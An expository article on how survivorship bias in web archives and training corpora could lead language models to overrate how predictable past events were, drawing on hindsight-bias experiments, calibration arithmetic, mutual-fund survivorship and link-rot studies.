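# Survivorship in the web record and language models' sense of how predictable the past was

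## Web records, training data and what it means for an event to be predictable

A large language model learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it, mostly from the web. Its estimate of how well people foresaw past events comes from the predictions, and later accounts of predictions, that were still available when someone collected the text. If correct predictions outlast wrong ones, the collected text makes the past look easier to foresee than it was, and the model may overestimate how well anyone can forecast events. This would be a case of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain after a selection. Researchers have measured several parts of the suspected process, but no published study appears to have tested it from end to end.

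Suppose that ten analysts each publish a prediction of an election, and three name the winner. Those three mention their success in their biographies, reporters quote them, and their articles stay online. Only one of the seven failed predictions stays online, in a blog post. The other six disappear when newsletters close, employers redesign their sites or authors delete old posts. Someone who searches years later finds four predictions, all genuine and three of them right. The hit rate, meaning the share of predictions that came true, was 30%, but the apparent hit rate, meaning the same share among the predictions still in the record, is 75%.

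### From a published page to a model's answer

Selection starts before any records are lost, because not everyone with an expectation publishes it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that people who expect AI to match human abilities within a decade tend to be more concerned than people who expect it to take a century, and so talk about it more. Even a stated expectation may not be counted as a prediction. If an interviewer asks whether AI will arrive by a certain year, answering "no" often doesn't look like a prediction, although answering "yes" does.

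A web page can stop working at its address (link rot), keep its address but change its text (content drift), or be deleted by its owner. Crawlers, programs that follow links and save copies of what they find, also miss some pages. Common Crawl, a public collection that many developers use for training, holds more than 300 billion pages from 18 years, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Each crawl is a snapshot, so a page that vanishes after being copied stays in the older snapshots, but one that vanishes before the crawler's first visit leaves no copy. The pages available for training therefore depend on which snapshots a developer uses. The popular C4 dataset comes from the April 2019 snapshot alone, so a forecast that its author took down in 2015 cannot have entered C4 from its original page, even if an earlier crawl copied it.

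Developers then filter the crawl, discarding pages that look like spam, contain offensive words or repeat other pages. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compares the rules behind four well-known datasets. WebText, which OpenAI used to train its early model GPT-2, included pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, the site's measure of approval. Other filters score a page by its resemblance to text that researchers already regard as good, such as Wikipedia. Neither kind of filter checks whether a prediction came true. But if people prefer to link to forecasts that worked out, a filter based on links will also select for those forecasts. Removing duplicates has the opposite effect, because it discards some of the extra copies of celebrated forecasts.

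The remaining text is the pretraining corpus, on which developers first train a model. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Later rounds of training teach it to follow instructions. The model's answer to a user's question may draw on both this training and retrieval, a search for documents made when the user asks. Lawfare describes the two as distinct information pipelines. Different material can be missing from each, because training text includes what survived until the crawl, while a live search reaches only what survives today.

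Desai and colleagues propose treating pretraining datasets as informal archives. Archivists call choosing what to keep "appraisal", and they have long studied the gaps, or "silences", it leaves in the record. Dataset builders make the same kind of choice, but mostly by algorithm, to improve model performance, and with much less documentation. Desai and colleagues observe that most pretraining datasets carry little or no information about where a text came from or its context, which makes it harder to tell a forecast made in 2007 from a recollection of it in 2010. They also note that a dataset may hold the only preserved copy of a page that its owner later edited or deleted, so the corpus could be a better record of failed predictions than the live web.

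### Three meanings of "predictable"

Calling an election predictable can mean that most predictions about it came true, that somebody predicted the result, or that an informed observer should have given the result a high probability beforehand. The loss of failed predictions affects each of these differently.

Survivorship directly inflates the hit rate, as in the jump from 30% to 75%. The size of the jump depends on the survival ratio, which is how many times more likely a correct prediction is to be in the record than a failed one.

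Losing failed predictions from the record need not change coverage, the share of events that somebody predicted. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences, so if 1,024 people each write down a different one, exactly one person gets all ten tosses right. Somebody predicted the event, but its chance was still one in 1,024. Losing the 1,023 failures leaves coverage at 100% and removes the evidence of how little that figure meant. Coverage also depends on which events are counted. A predicted war that never broke out is not an event, so coverage ignores the false alarm. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes a "reporting bias" in written text, in which people write about the extraordinary and leave the ordinary unsaid, so an event's frequency in text is a poor guide to its frequency in the world.

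Forecastability is how well an informed observer could have predicted an event from what was known beforehand. The hit rate alone doesn't determine it. If the eventual winner had a 30% chance on the evidence, all ten analysts could sensibly have named the favourite, and the hit rate would be zero. Lost failures distort readers' estimates of forecastability. With six of the seven wrong analyses gone, most of the remaining arguments point towards what happened, so a reader who estimates the odds from them will overestimate how likely that outcome was.

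Checking such a probability takes many forecasts, because a single event provides no tally to compare it with. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, gives the example of someone who says that the chance of a nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%, and asks who can prove him wrong. No such war happened, so the only estimate we can rule out is 100%.

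### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. The Brier score grades each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then averages the results over all forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

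If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 60% to an event that does not, the squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The Brier score is their average, 0.20, which is slightly better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 50% to both. If the failed forecast is deleted from the record, the score drops to 0.04 and the forecaster looks much more skilled. Two forecasts are far too few to judge calibration, but the same deletion across hundreds would distort that measure too, because it would remove the misses from every group of similar probabilities.

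A forecaster can also be well calibrated and still score poorly. Someone who gives 50% to each of two events, one of which happens, is perfectly calibrated on that small sample but gets a Brier score of 0.25, because the forecasts don't indicate which event is more likely.

A model that treated the surviving record as representative would make worse forecasts. If it gave each analyst's prediction a 75% chance of coming true, and 30% of such predictions did, its average Brier score would be about 0.41. Giving each prediction a 30% chance, the true rate, would have scored 0.21 (lower is better).

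A record can mislead even if nobody deletes anything from it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people estimate when unscheduled events will happen. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows that scoring only the events that have already occurred over-represents those that came early, which makes forecasters who expected them soon look more accurate than they are. The paper treats this as an easily removed artifact of how analysts assemble the data. A web archive is harder to correct because nobody has a list of what is missing.

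### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Missing pages are one reason the past can look predictable. Another is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning of it. This bias affects even people who have every document.

Fischhoff gave 100 students in Jerusalem a 150-word passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. A Before group of 20 read only the passage. Four After groups of 20 also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, with a different outcome for each group. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the passage. Three of the four After groups were told a false outcome, so real knowledge of the war cannot explain the result.

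| Outcome | Mean probability, no outcome given | Mean probability, told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the design six times, with four different events. Reporting an outcome raised its judged probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its odds. The less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its odds rose. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students told that the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses than did students told that the Gurkhas had won, who thought it rather irrelevant.

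Telling people to set the outcome aside hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students had to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but knowing it still raised the probability they gave the reported outcome by 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the result, and the increase was 8.7 points. In a follow-up, people forecast the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their forecasts. They remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not.

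The replication record for this paper is mixed. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), and two failures. The broader finding has more support. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reviews evidence from many experimental and real-world settings. It also finds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it.

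Upward revisions can be correct, because an outcome carries information about the process behind it. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, which makes the chance of blue on the fifth draw 50%. The fifth ball is blue. It is now right to raise one's estimate of the share of blue balls somewhat. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of blue rises to four in seven, or 57%. The error is to revise by more than the outcome warrants, or to believe that one held the revised view all along.

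*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting passages in news that may bias a reader, lists signs of the bias in written text, including phrases such as "it was inevitable" and selectively citing early warnings while ignoring the uncertainty of the time. A writer who knows the outcome looks for people who foresaw it and quotes them, which adds another copy of their correct predictions to the web.

### Survivorship, hindsight and lookahead

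Survivorship bias is a fault in the sample. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) gives the example of mutual funds. If a database has past returns only for funds that later did well enough to stay open, the average past return is too high, however careful the analyst. Adding the funds that closed corrects this. Hindsight bias is a fault in judgment. Fischhoff's students showed it with a complete passage in front of them, so giving them more documents would not have removed it.

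Lookahead bias occurs when knowledge of what happened later contaminates a forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe the case of Kodak, whose shares rose by about 318% on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and that date, and asked whether the price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If it correctly "forecasts" the rise when shown the original headline, it may therefore be remembering the outcome. Gao and colleagues note that models are trained on retrospective accounts as well as news from the time.

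Sarkar and Vafa define exactly when a forecast uses information it should not have. They split an outcome Y into μ, the part a person could predict from the information available at the time, and ε, an unpredictable remainder, so that Y = μ + ε. A forecast that uses only the information available at the time cannot correlate with ε, so if Cov(forecast, ε) ≠ 0, the forecast uses other information.

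They then describe two ways in which such information gets in. The obvious one is text written after the event. The other is selection, which can happen even when every word in the corpus predates the event. In their example, small and large firms are equally likely to have a bad quarter, but a bad quarter is more likely to put a small firm out of business. A corpus of news about surviving firms will then over-represent the small firms that did well, and a model trained on it will overestimate how well small firms do.

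The worry about the web record is nearly the same, with predictions in the place of firms. A corpus containing only articles from before the election could still leak the result through which articles people chose to keep. The same is true of the training data for vintage language models, which developers train only on text from before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) recommends a strict cutoff because a modern model's apparent foresight "could simply be memorized hindsight". The cutoff removes later text, but the earlier text that remains still reflects the choices of librarians and publishers who knew what happened in the following decades.

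### The hypothesis as a chain of claims

The suspicion about language models combines five claims:

1. Failed predictions vanish from the web more often than vindicated ones.
2. Text written after an outcome quotes and retells vindicated predictions more often than failed ones.
3. Crawling and filtering preserve this skew, or at least do not cancel it.
4. Training passes the skew on to the model.
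5. The model, as a result, overrates forecastability, for past events and perhaps for future ones.

Either of the first two claims could start the skew without the other. The argument also needs all three remaining claims, and each could be false. Spectacularly wrong forecasts are extraordinary too, and people like to quote them. Old snapshots of web pages may preserve what authors deleted. Models are also trained on books and papers about how badly experts forecast, and might learn to discount the success stories.

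The closest existing studies each address only one link in the argument. Sarkar and Vafa describe the mechanism of selection, but they ran their main tests on a model whose training text extended years past most of the events in question, so the results cannot show how much selection alone contributes. Gupta and MacAvaney (2022), in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, measured harm from survivorship in training data in a different field, search. MS MARCO is a large set of search queries. Its builders dropped 38–45% of the queries because annotators had found no answer, although around two thirds of those turned out to be answerable. When Gupta and MacAvaney exaggerated this loss and trained search models on the remaining data, the models performed up to 9.9% worse on more completely annotated data. This result makes the fourth claim more plausible, but the study did not test forecasts.

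*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests whether models commit survivorship bias when they reason about a described sample. A model could pass that test and still have learned from a skewed corpus, because nothing in the corpus marks what is absent. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026) encountered this problem when auditing how models value works in the Metropolitan Museum's archives. The audit had to drop 41.2% of the objects because their records named no creator, and the paper concedes that fair treatment of the remaining, mostly canonical works cannot reveal exclusions that took place before cataloguing. Likewise, checking a model only against predictions that are still online cannot reveal any skew caused by the loss of the others.

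In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that archives reflect selective production and preservation. They had 240 people interact with either a model trained on pre-1930 text or a current one, and the model trained on pre-1930 text weakened participants' belief that people used to be more moral. The study measured human participants' beliefs about morality and did not vary what the archive had kept.

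The phrase "digital survivorship bias" already refers to a broader thesis that platform rules, avoidance of controversy and barriers to access determine what text reaches training, whatever its intellectual value. The accompanying test put ethically awkward questions to four large models. None refused, and every answer came with an ethical framing. This is evidence about how models phrase their answers after developers have deliberately trained them in what to say. The test did not trace the phrasing to missing documents or measure whether the models overestimate how predictable the past was.

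## How unequal survival changes the apparent success rate of predictions

Suppose analysts publish 1,000 predictions and 300 come true. Years later, 60% of the correct predictions are still in the record, but only 20% of the failed ones. A reader finds 180 correct predictions and 140 failed ones. The true hit rate was 30%, but the apparent hit rate is 180 out of 320, or 56%.

Only the ratio between the two survival rates matters. A vindicated prediction was three times as likely to survive as a failed one, so the survival ratio r is 3. With survival rates of 6% and 2%, the reader would find 18 vindicated predictions and 14 failed ones, which is 56% again. In general, if the true hit rate is h and a failed prediction survives with probability s, a vindicated one survives with probability rs. Out of N predictions, hrsN vindicated ones and (1 − h)sN failed ones remain. N and s cancel when we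 work out the vindicated share:

apparent hit rate = hr / (hr + 1 − h)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of vindicated predictions for each failed one. Unequal survival multiplies the odds by r, so if r is 3, odds of 3:7 become 9:7. In the earlier example of ten election analysts, r was 7, which raised the odds from 3:7 to 3:1, an apparent success rate of 75%.

| True hit rate | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
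|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 25% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 39% | 46% | 56% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 75% |
| 70% | 54% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 96% |

Statisticians use the same arithmetic when they discard data on purpose. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) discusses models that estimate the chance of a rare event such as fraud. To save computing time, developers often keep every fraudulent transaction but only a random fraction of the legitimate ones. If they keep one legitimate transaction in ten, the odds of fraud in the data are ten times the real odds, and a model trained on them will generally overestimate the risk. Dividing the model's odds by ten corrects this if the model fits its training data well.

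### Heavy losses without a skew

If r = 1, the hit rate stays unbiased however much disappears. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (Sklar, 2022) gives the example of 2,000 photographs with lions and 400,000 without. Discarding three quarters of all the photographs at random leaves 500 with lions and 100,000 without, so lions still appear in about 0.5% of them. Discarding three quarters of only the lionless photographs removes almost the same number but leaves 2,000 with lions and 100,000 without, which raises the share to about 2%.

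Link rot unrelated to whether predictions came true could therefore destroy 99% of them without making the past look more predictable, but it would make estimates noisier. If only ten predictions remained from a set with a true hit rate of 30%, the apparent rate would have about a 30% chance of being either at most 10% or at least 50%.

An r below 1 makes the past look less predictable than it was. If people preserve embarrassing failures twice as often as successes, a true hit rate of 30% looks like 18%. The formula allows r to be above or below 1, so we need evidence to tell which it is.

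### Losses in several stages

A prediction has to get through several stages to reach a training corpus. As an invented example, let vindicated predictions be 1.1 times as likely as failed ones to escape link rot, 1.3 times as likely to escape deletion by their authors, 1.5 times as likely to attract the links that lead a crawler to them, and 1.2 times as likely to pass the developer's filters. If the stages act independently, the ratios multiply:

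1.1 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 2.57

None of these stages alone would raise a 30% hit rate above 39%, but together they raise it to 52%. A further stage that favoured failed predictions two to one would halve the overall ratio to 1.29 and lower the apparent hit rate to 36%.

Independence here means that, within each group of predictions, getting through one stage does not change the chance of getting through the next. This assumption fails if two stages remove the same pages. For example, 90% of vindicated predictions and 45% of failed ones might be on pages with links from other sites. If a web host deletes unlinked pages and a crawler skips them, either rule alone gives r = 2, so multiplying the ratios gives 4 and an apparent hit rate of 63%. But once the host has deleted the unlinked pages, the crawler removes nothing more, so the overall ratio is still 2 and the apparent hit rate is 46%.

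Stages can also distort the hit rate more together than the product of their ratios implies. For example, authors might delete half of the failed predictions because they attract mocking links, while crawlers never find the other half because nobody links to them. If every correct prediction survives, each stage alone gives r = 2, for a product of 4. Together, the stages remove every failure, and the apparent hit rate is 100%.

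The ratios from each stage can be multiplied safely only if each is calculated from predictions that survived all the earlier stages. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, similarly warn that their corrections for deliberate sampling by outcome assume random selection within each outcome, and that non-random selection in several stages requires other methods.

They also warn against selecting the two groups in different ways, for example by comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients have all sought medical care. Similarly, someone who took successful predictions from pundits' biographies and failed ones from a general web crawl would be comparing famous forecasters with mostly obscure ones.

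### How copying makes neutral loss selective

Copying can skew the record even if a page's content has no effect on whether it survives. If each copy of a prediction independently has a 60% chance of surviving, a prediction with one copy survives 60% of the time. A prediction with five copies disappears only if all five are lost, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so it survives about 99% of the time. If correct predictions have five copies each and failed ones have one, r is 0.99 / 0.60 = 1.65, and a true hit rate of 30% appears to be 41%.

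That figure counts each distinct prediction once. Counting every surviving copy instead gives an average of 3 copies for each vindicated prediction and 0.6 for each failed one, a ratio of 5, so the apparent hit rate is 68%. The 68% does not depend on loss, because each vindicated prediction already had five times as many copies as each failed one before any disappeared. The apparent hit rate among distinct predictions does depend on loss, and gets closer to 68% as more copies disappear. It is 32% if 90% of copies survive and 64% if only 10% do. Removing duplicates from a corpus therefore cannot fully correct the skew, since it does not bring back the failed predictions that lost their only copy.

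Extra copies help less if they are likely to disappear together. If a website has a 40% chance of closing, five copies on it are no safer than one.

Medieval literature shows how much the survival rates of works and copies can differ. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) counted the surviving manuscripts of heroic and chivalric tales in six European languages and found 799 works in 3,648 documents. They estimated the number of lost works with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. It uses the number of works that survive in exactly one document, 326, and in exactly two, 143. If many works survive in only one document, many others have probably been lost entirely. The estimate of lost works is 326² / (2 × 143), or about 372, which the method treats as a minimum. By this estimate, 68% of the works survive but only 9% of the documents.

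Works with few copies are the most likely to be lost. Kestemont and colleagues estimate that 81% of Irish works survive but only 54% of French ones, and they attribute part of the difference to Irish copies being spread more evenly across works. A larger share of Irish documents also survives, 19% against 5%, so evenness cannot explain the whole gap.

Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, simulated the history of the French tales. At each step, every manuscript has a small chance of being copied and a small chance of being lost. Copying stops after 250 simulated years, but losses continue for another 250. Under the settings that best match the surviving evidence, 40–50% of works and about 1% of manuscripts survive. Every work starts with the same prospects, so only luck determines which ones end up with many copies and which vanish.

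In this model, a small advantage in copying would compound over time. With a copying rate of 0.0085 per step and a loss rate of 0.004, both within the best-fitting range, a work has about a 40% chance of surviving. A 10% higher copying rate raises that chance to 50% and multiplies the expected number of surviving manuscripts by 2.3. If 30% of predictions came true and those predictions had this advantage over failed ones, they would make up 35% of the surviving distinct predictions and 50% of the surviving copies. The web differs from a medieval library in many ways, so these figures only illustrate the compounding.

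Some real works have far more copies than the simulation predicts. Camps and colleagues suggest that this might be because scribes reworked old texts into new ones, and that selection may also have affected which texts survived.

### Calibration in a record with missing forecasts

Unequal survival also makes well-calibrated forecasters look miscalibrated. Take a large set of calibrated forecasts that each gave an event a 70% chance. If the ones that turned out right are twice as likely to survive as the others, the ratio of right to wrong forecasts goes from 7:3 to 14:3, and the events appear to have happened 82% of the time.

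The effect on low probabilities depends on which forecasts people preserve. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance thought it probably would not happen. If people are more likely to keep forecasts that favoured the actual outcome, 30% forecasts survive more often when the event did not happen, which lowers the apparent frequency. If people are more likely to keep forecasts about events that did happen, perhaps because later readers look those events up, the apparent frequency rises at every probability level. The table shows both cases for calibrated forecasts and a ratio of 2.

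| Stated probability | Apparent frequency if people keep forecasts that leaned the right way | Apparent frequency if people keep forecasts about events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 30% | 18% | 46% |
| 70% | 82% | 82% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% |

If events with a stated probability of 70% happened 82% of the time in the surviving record, the true frequency could be anything strictly between 0 and 100%, because for each true frequency some value of r produces an apparent frequency of 82%. Calibrated forecasters and r = 2 would produce it, as would a true frequency of 76% and r = 1.5. A reader who concludes that the events were more forecastable than anyone thought, or that the forecasters had good evidence but were too cautious, is assuming that r = 1. Collecting more of the surviving forecasts makes the 82% more precise but does not narrow down the true frequency.

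Researchers can recover the true rate if they have information from outside the sample. King and Zeng use a dataset of 303,814 pairs of countries, each in a particular year, of which 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. They recommend that researchers save effort by studying all the wars and only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs. If the two groups were equal in size, half of the sample would be at war, but researchers would still know the true rate because a list of all wars is easy to obtain. The equivalent for predictions would be a complete list of the predictions people made, or a separate estimate of r.

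Even knowing r may not be enough if the surviving text has also changed. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compares ways of rebalancing data in which one outcome is rare. It reports that a formula can repair a model's probabilities after random deletion of the more common outcome, but not after SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rarer one. The synthetic examples change what the rare cases look like, as well as their number. Retelling could have a similar effect on predictions that came true if later writers make a vague forecast sound more exact than it was.

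### Survivorship in mutual funds

Finance researchers were able to measure survivorship bias because they could trace many of the investment funds that closed. *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) compares funds whose managers choose investments with funds that track an index. It starts with every fund that existed at the beginning of a period, including those that later closed. The table gives its results for one category, funds that hold a broad mix of large American companies, over periods ending in December 2025. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

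| Period | Funds at start | Survived | Survived and beat index funds | Success rate among survivors | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 439 | 95.2% | 32.1% | 33.7% | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 400 | 77.0% | 23.8% | 30.9% | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 383 | 62.4% | 8.1% | 13.0% | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 485 | 36.5% | 6.4% | 17.5% | 3.1 |

Over 20 years, counting only surviving funds would nearly triple the apparent success rate. Part of this increase comes from the definition of success. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026), the following edition, explains that a fund must survive the whole period to count as a success. A fund that was ahead when it closed therefore counts as a failure, and r cannot fall below 1.

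*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002), the standard study of the effect on returns, avoids this problem by using the returns that funds earned before they closed. It covers all known diversified US equity funds from 1962 to 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end, and these had performed about 4% a year worse than the survivors. Carhart and colleagues took every possible sample period of a given length within those years and calculated the average return first for all the funds, then for only those still open at the end of the sample. Leaving out the closed funds raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 in five-year samples and about 1 in samples longer than 15 years. These figures may be slightly too low, because 53 of the closed funds had no data on returns.

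The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one. A return from the middle of a long sample counts towards several decisions about whether to close the fund, so survivors' returns from those years have been filtered more times than their returns from the final year. If closure depended on a single year's return, the bias would be the same in samples of any length.

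*Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed that leaving out funds that did not survive can also make past performance seem to predict later performance. If some funds take larger risks than others, the risky ones that survive are those whose risks paid off both early and late. A study of survivors would then find that funds that did well early also tended to do well later, even if no manager had any skill.

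Carhart and colleagues found the opposite. Past performance predicted later performance in the full set of funds, but less strongly among the survivors. When funds close after several bad years, most of those removed did badly in both the earlier and later periods, and their records are part of the evidence that performance persists. The survivors therefore looked better on average, but their results looked harder to predict. If forecasters who fail repeatedly disappear from the web, the remaining record could likewise make the average hit rate look too high and hide real differences in skill.

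## Link rot and what web crawls keep

Finance researchers could study closed funds because someone had kept records of them. The closest equivalent for web pages is an old crawl, which shows what was online when the crawler visited. In the Pew Research Center report *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) drew about 91,000 pages at random from a Common Crawl snapshot for each year from 2013 to 2023. They tried to open all of these pages, nearly a million, in October and early November 2023.

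A quarter of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. Older samples had generally lost more, although the 2019 sample had lost 32% and the 2017 sample 26%. Of all the pages, 16% had disappeared from websites that still worked, and the other 9% had disappeared along with the whole site.

Chapekis and colleagues also checked the references in 50,000 English Wikipedia articles. About 11% of the links were dead, and 54% of the articles had at least one dead link. When a link stops working, the sentence that cites it stays in the article. A reader can still learn that someone predicted a recession, but may not be able to check what that person wrote.

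Posts on Twitter (now X) disappeared faster. Of 4.8 million tweets from March and April 2023, 18% were no longer public by mid-June. In about 60% of cases the whole account had closed or become private, and in the rest only the tweet was gone. Half of the tweets that disappeared did so within six days, too soon for most forecasts to have failed, though a prediction about a football match that weekend could have. Tracking ended after three months, so it would have missed anyone who deleted a forecast for 2024 after it failed.

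### Dead addresses and changed pages

Text can survive after its web address stops working. *Is This a Good Title?* (2010) recounts an earlier survey of web addresses in computer science papers from the 1990s. Between 23% and 53% of the addresses no longer worked, but a partly manual search found all but 3% of the material. Authors often repost academic work, so ordinary pages may be harder to find again.

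An address that works can also lead to the wrong text, a problem called content drift. Chapekis and colleagues deliberately left this out. They counted a page as gone only if its site's address led nowhere or its server returned one of nine error codes. If an institute replaces its economic outlook every January at the same address, the old forecasts disappear from the live web, but this method still counts the page as available.

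Garg, Alam and colleagues (*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, 2024) revisited 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of dated page copies. Of these, 489, from 82 domains, now redirected to the music video used in the "rickrolling" prank. An automated test counts them all as working. Even so, only 35% of the full sample still worked in 2023. The sample went back to 1996, and the researchers chose addresses differently from the Pew team, so the two loss rates are not directly comparable.

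### Does a page's survival depend on its accuracy?

None of these studies sorted pages by whether they contained a correct prediction, so they measure how much was lost but not the survival ratio r.

The amount of link rot limits how large the skew can be. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 predictions came true and that link rot removed 380 of the 1,000, matching Pew's 38% figure for 2013. In the most extreme case, all 380 were failures, so the remaining 620 would include all 300 vindicated predictions, giving an apparent hit rate of 48% and an r of about 2.2. If link rot instead removed 30% of the vindicated predictions and 41% of the failed ones, the apparent hit rate would be only 34%. At the 65% loss that Garg and colleagues found, the extreme case would give a hit rate of about 85%. If link rot mainly removed correct predictions, the apparent hit rate would fall below the true 30%.

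A forecast's failure can't explain the loss of a page that disappeared before the outcome was known. Most forecasts are on pages below a site's home page, and these deeper pages tend to be short-lived. Among addresses that had died, Garg and colleagues found a median lifespan of 1.3 years for deeper pages and 8.8 years for home pages. Only 4% of the dead deeper pages had lasted more than ten years, partly because many had first been archived too recently to reach that age. Much of the link rot affecting ten-year forecasts would probably happen before anyone knew whether they were right.

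Early losses could still be related to accuracy through a common cause. A well-funded institute might make better forecasts and also pay someone to maintain its old pages.

Website redesigns and moves probably remove many predictions regardless of accuracy. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes a Pakistani embassy school in Tehran that moved its website to a new domain and lost the old site's visible contents. But if staff choose which articles to transfer, they may prefer those that still look right.

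Popular pages might last longer, because their owners have more reason to keep them. Tweets that vanished tended to come from newer accounts with fewer followers. In the Pew study, dead links were about equally common on pages of the most and least visited news sites (25% and 26%), but these links led to other websites, so the figures don't show how long the news sites kept their own articles.

Whole websites can disappear when their owners stop paying for the domain. In Garg and colleagues' sample, 36% of domains no longer existed, and those domains accounted for 22% of the addresses. The data do not show why each domain lapsed.

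Company failure is the clearest case in which a prediction's accuracy could affect whether it stays online. For example, a start-up's website might predict that a million households will use its delivery drones by 2020. If the business collapses, the prediction fails and nobody renews the domain, while a successful rival keeps its own bold prediction in its press archive. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens. If the 9% of pages that the Pew study found lost with their whole site had all contained failed predictions, a true hit rate of 30% would appear to be 33% among the surviving pages.

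A website can also disappear because its owner succeeded. A larger company may buy a start-up and shut its old site, or an academic whose forecasts attract attention may take a better job and lose the web page at the old university. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* advises authors to use a central repository and avoid addresses that depend on a personal directory.

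### How many dead pages have copies

The Pew team did not check whether archives held copies of the dead pages. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, published in April 2026, did so using the Pew team's list of addresses. About 38% of the pages sampled from 2013 were dead, and the Wayback Machine had copies of about 38% of those, or roughly 15% of the whole 2013 sample. The report's opening summary and the Internet Archive's help site wrongly give 15% as the share of dead pages rescued, which is less than half the true rate for 2013.

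| Sample | Dead, as a share of all pages | Dead but in the Wayback Machine, as a share of all pages | Share of dead pages with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages from the 2013 crawl | 38% | about 15% | about 38% |
| Pages from all the crawls, 2013–2023 | 27% | 13% | 48% |
| Full Pew list, including links from news, government and Wikipedia pages | 26% | 16% | 62% |
| External links in *New York Times* articles from 2013 | 40% | 38% | 95% |

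The second row lists 27% of pages as dead, compared with 25% in the Pew study, because the Internet Archive counts more kinds of error as a dead page.

The higher rescue rates may be inflated. In *Lost, but Preserved*, an earlier version of the analysis, Alam and Graham (2025) explain that the Archive has loaded recent Common Crawl data into the Wayback Machine. The Pew sample also came from Common Crawl, so nearly all its dead pages from the last three years appear to have been rescued. The *New York Times* figure is also likely too high, because Alam and Graham took the links from articles that the Wayback Machine had already saved. The 2013 figure avoids both problems.

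By that figure, the Wayback Machine has no copy of about 62% of the dead pages from 2013. But the Pew team found all of those pages in Common Crawl, so training data from its 2013 snapshot can include pages that are no longer online and that the Wayback Machine never saved.

### When link rot affects a training corpus

Common Crawl publishes separate snapshots and keeps the old ones. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawler captured 2.14 billion pages in two weeks, including 0.7 billion at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl added 2.16 billion more in October. Nobody can deliberately favour correct predictions in a snapshot taken before an outcome, because nobody yet knows which ones are correct.

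FineWeb, a public training dataset that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, combines filtered text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2013, so it can include a forecast that went offline years before Hugging Face built the dataset.

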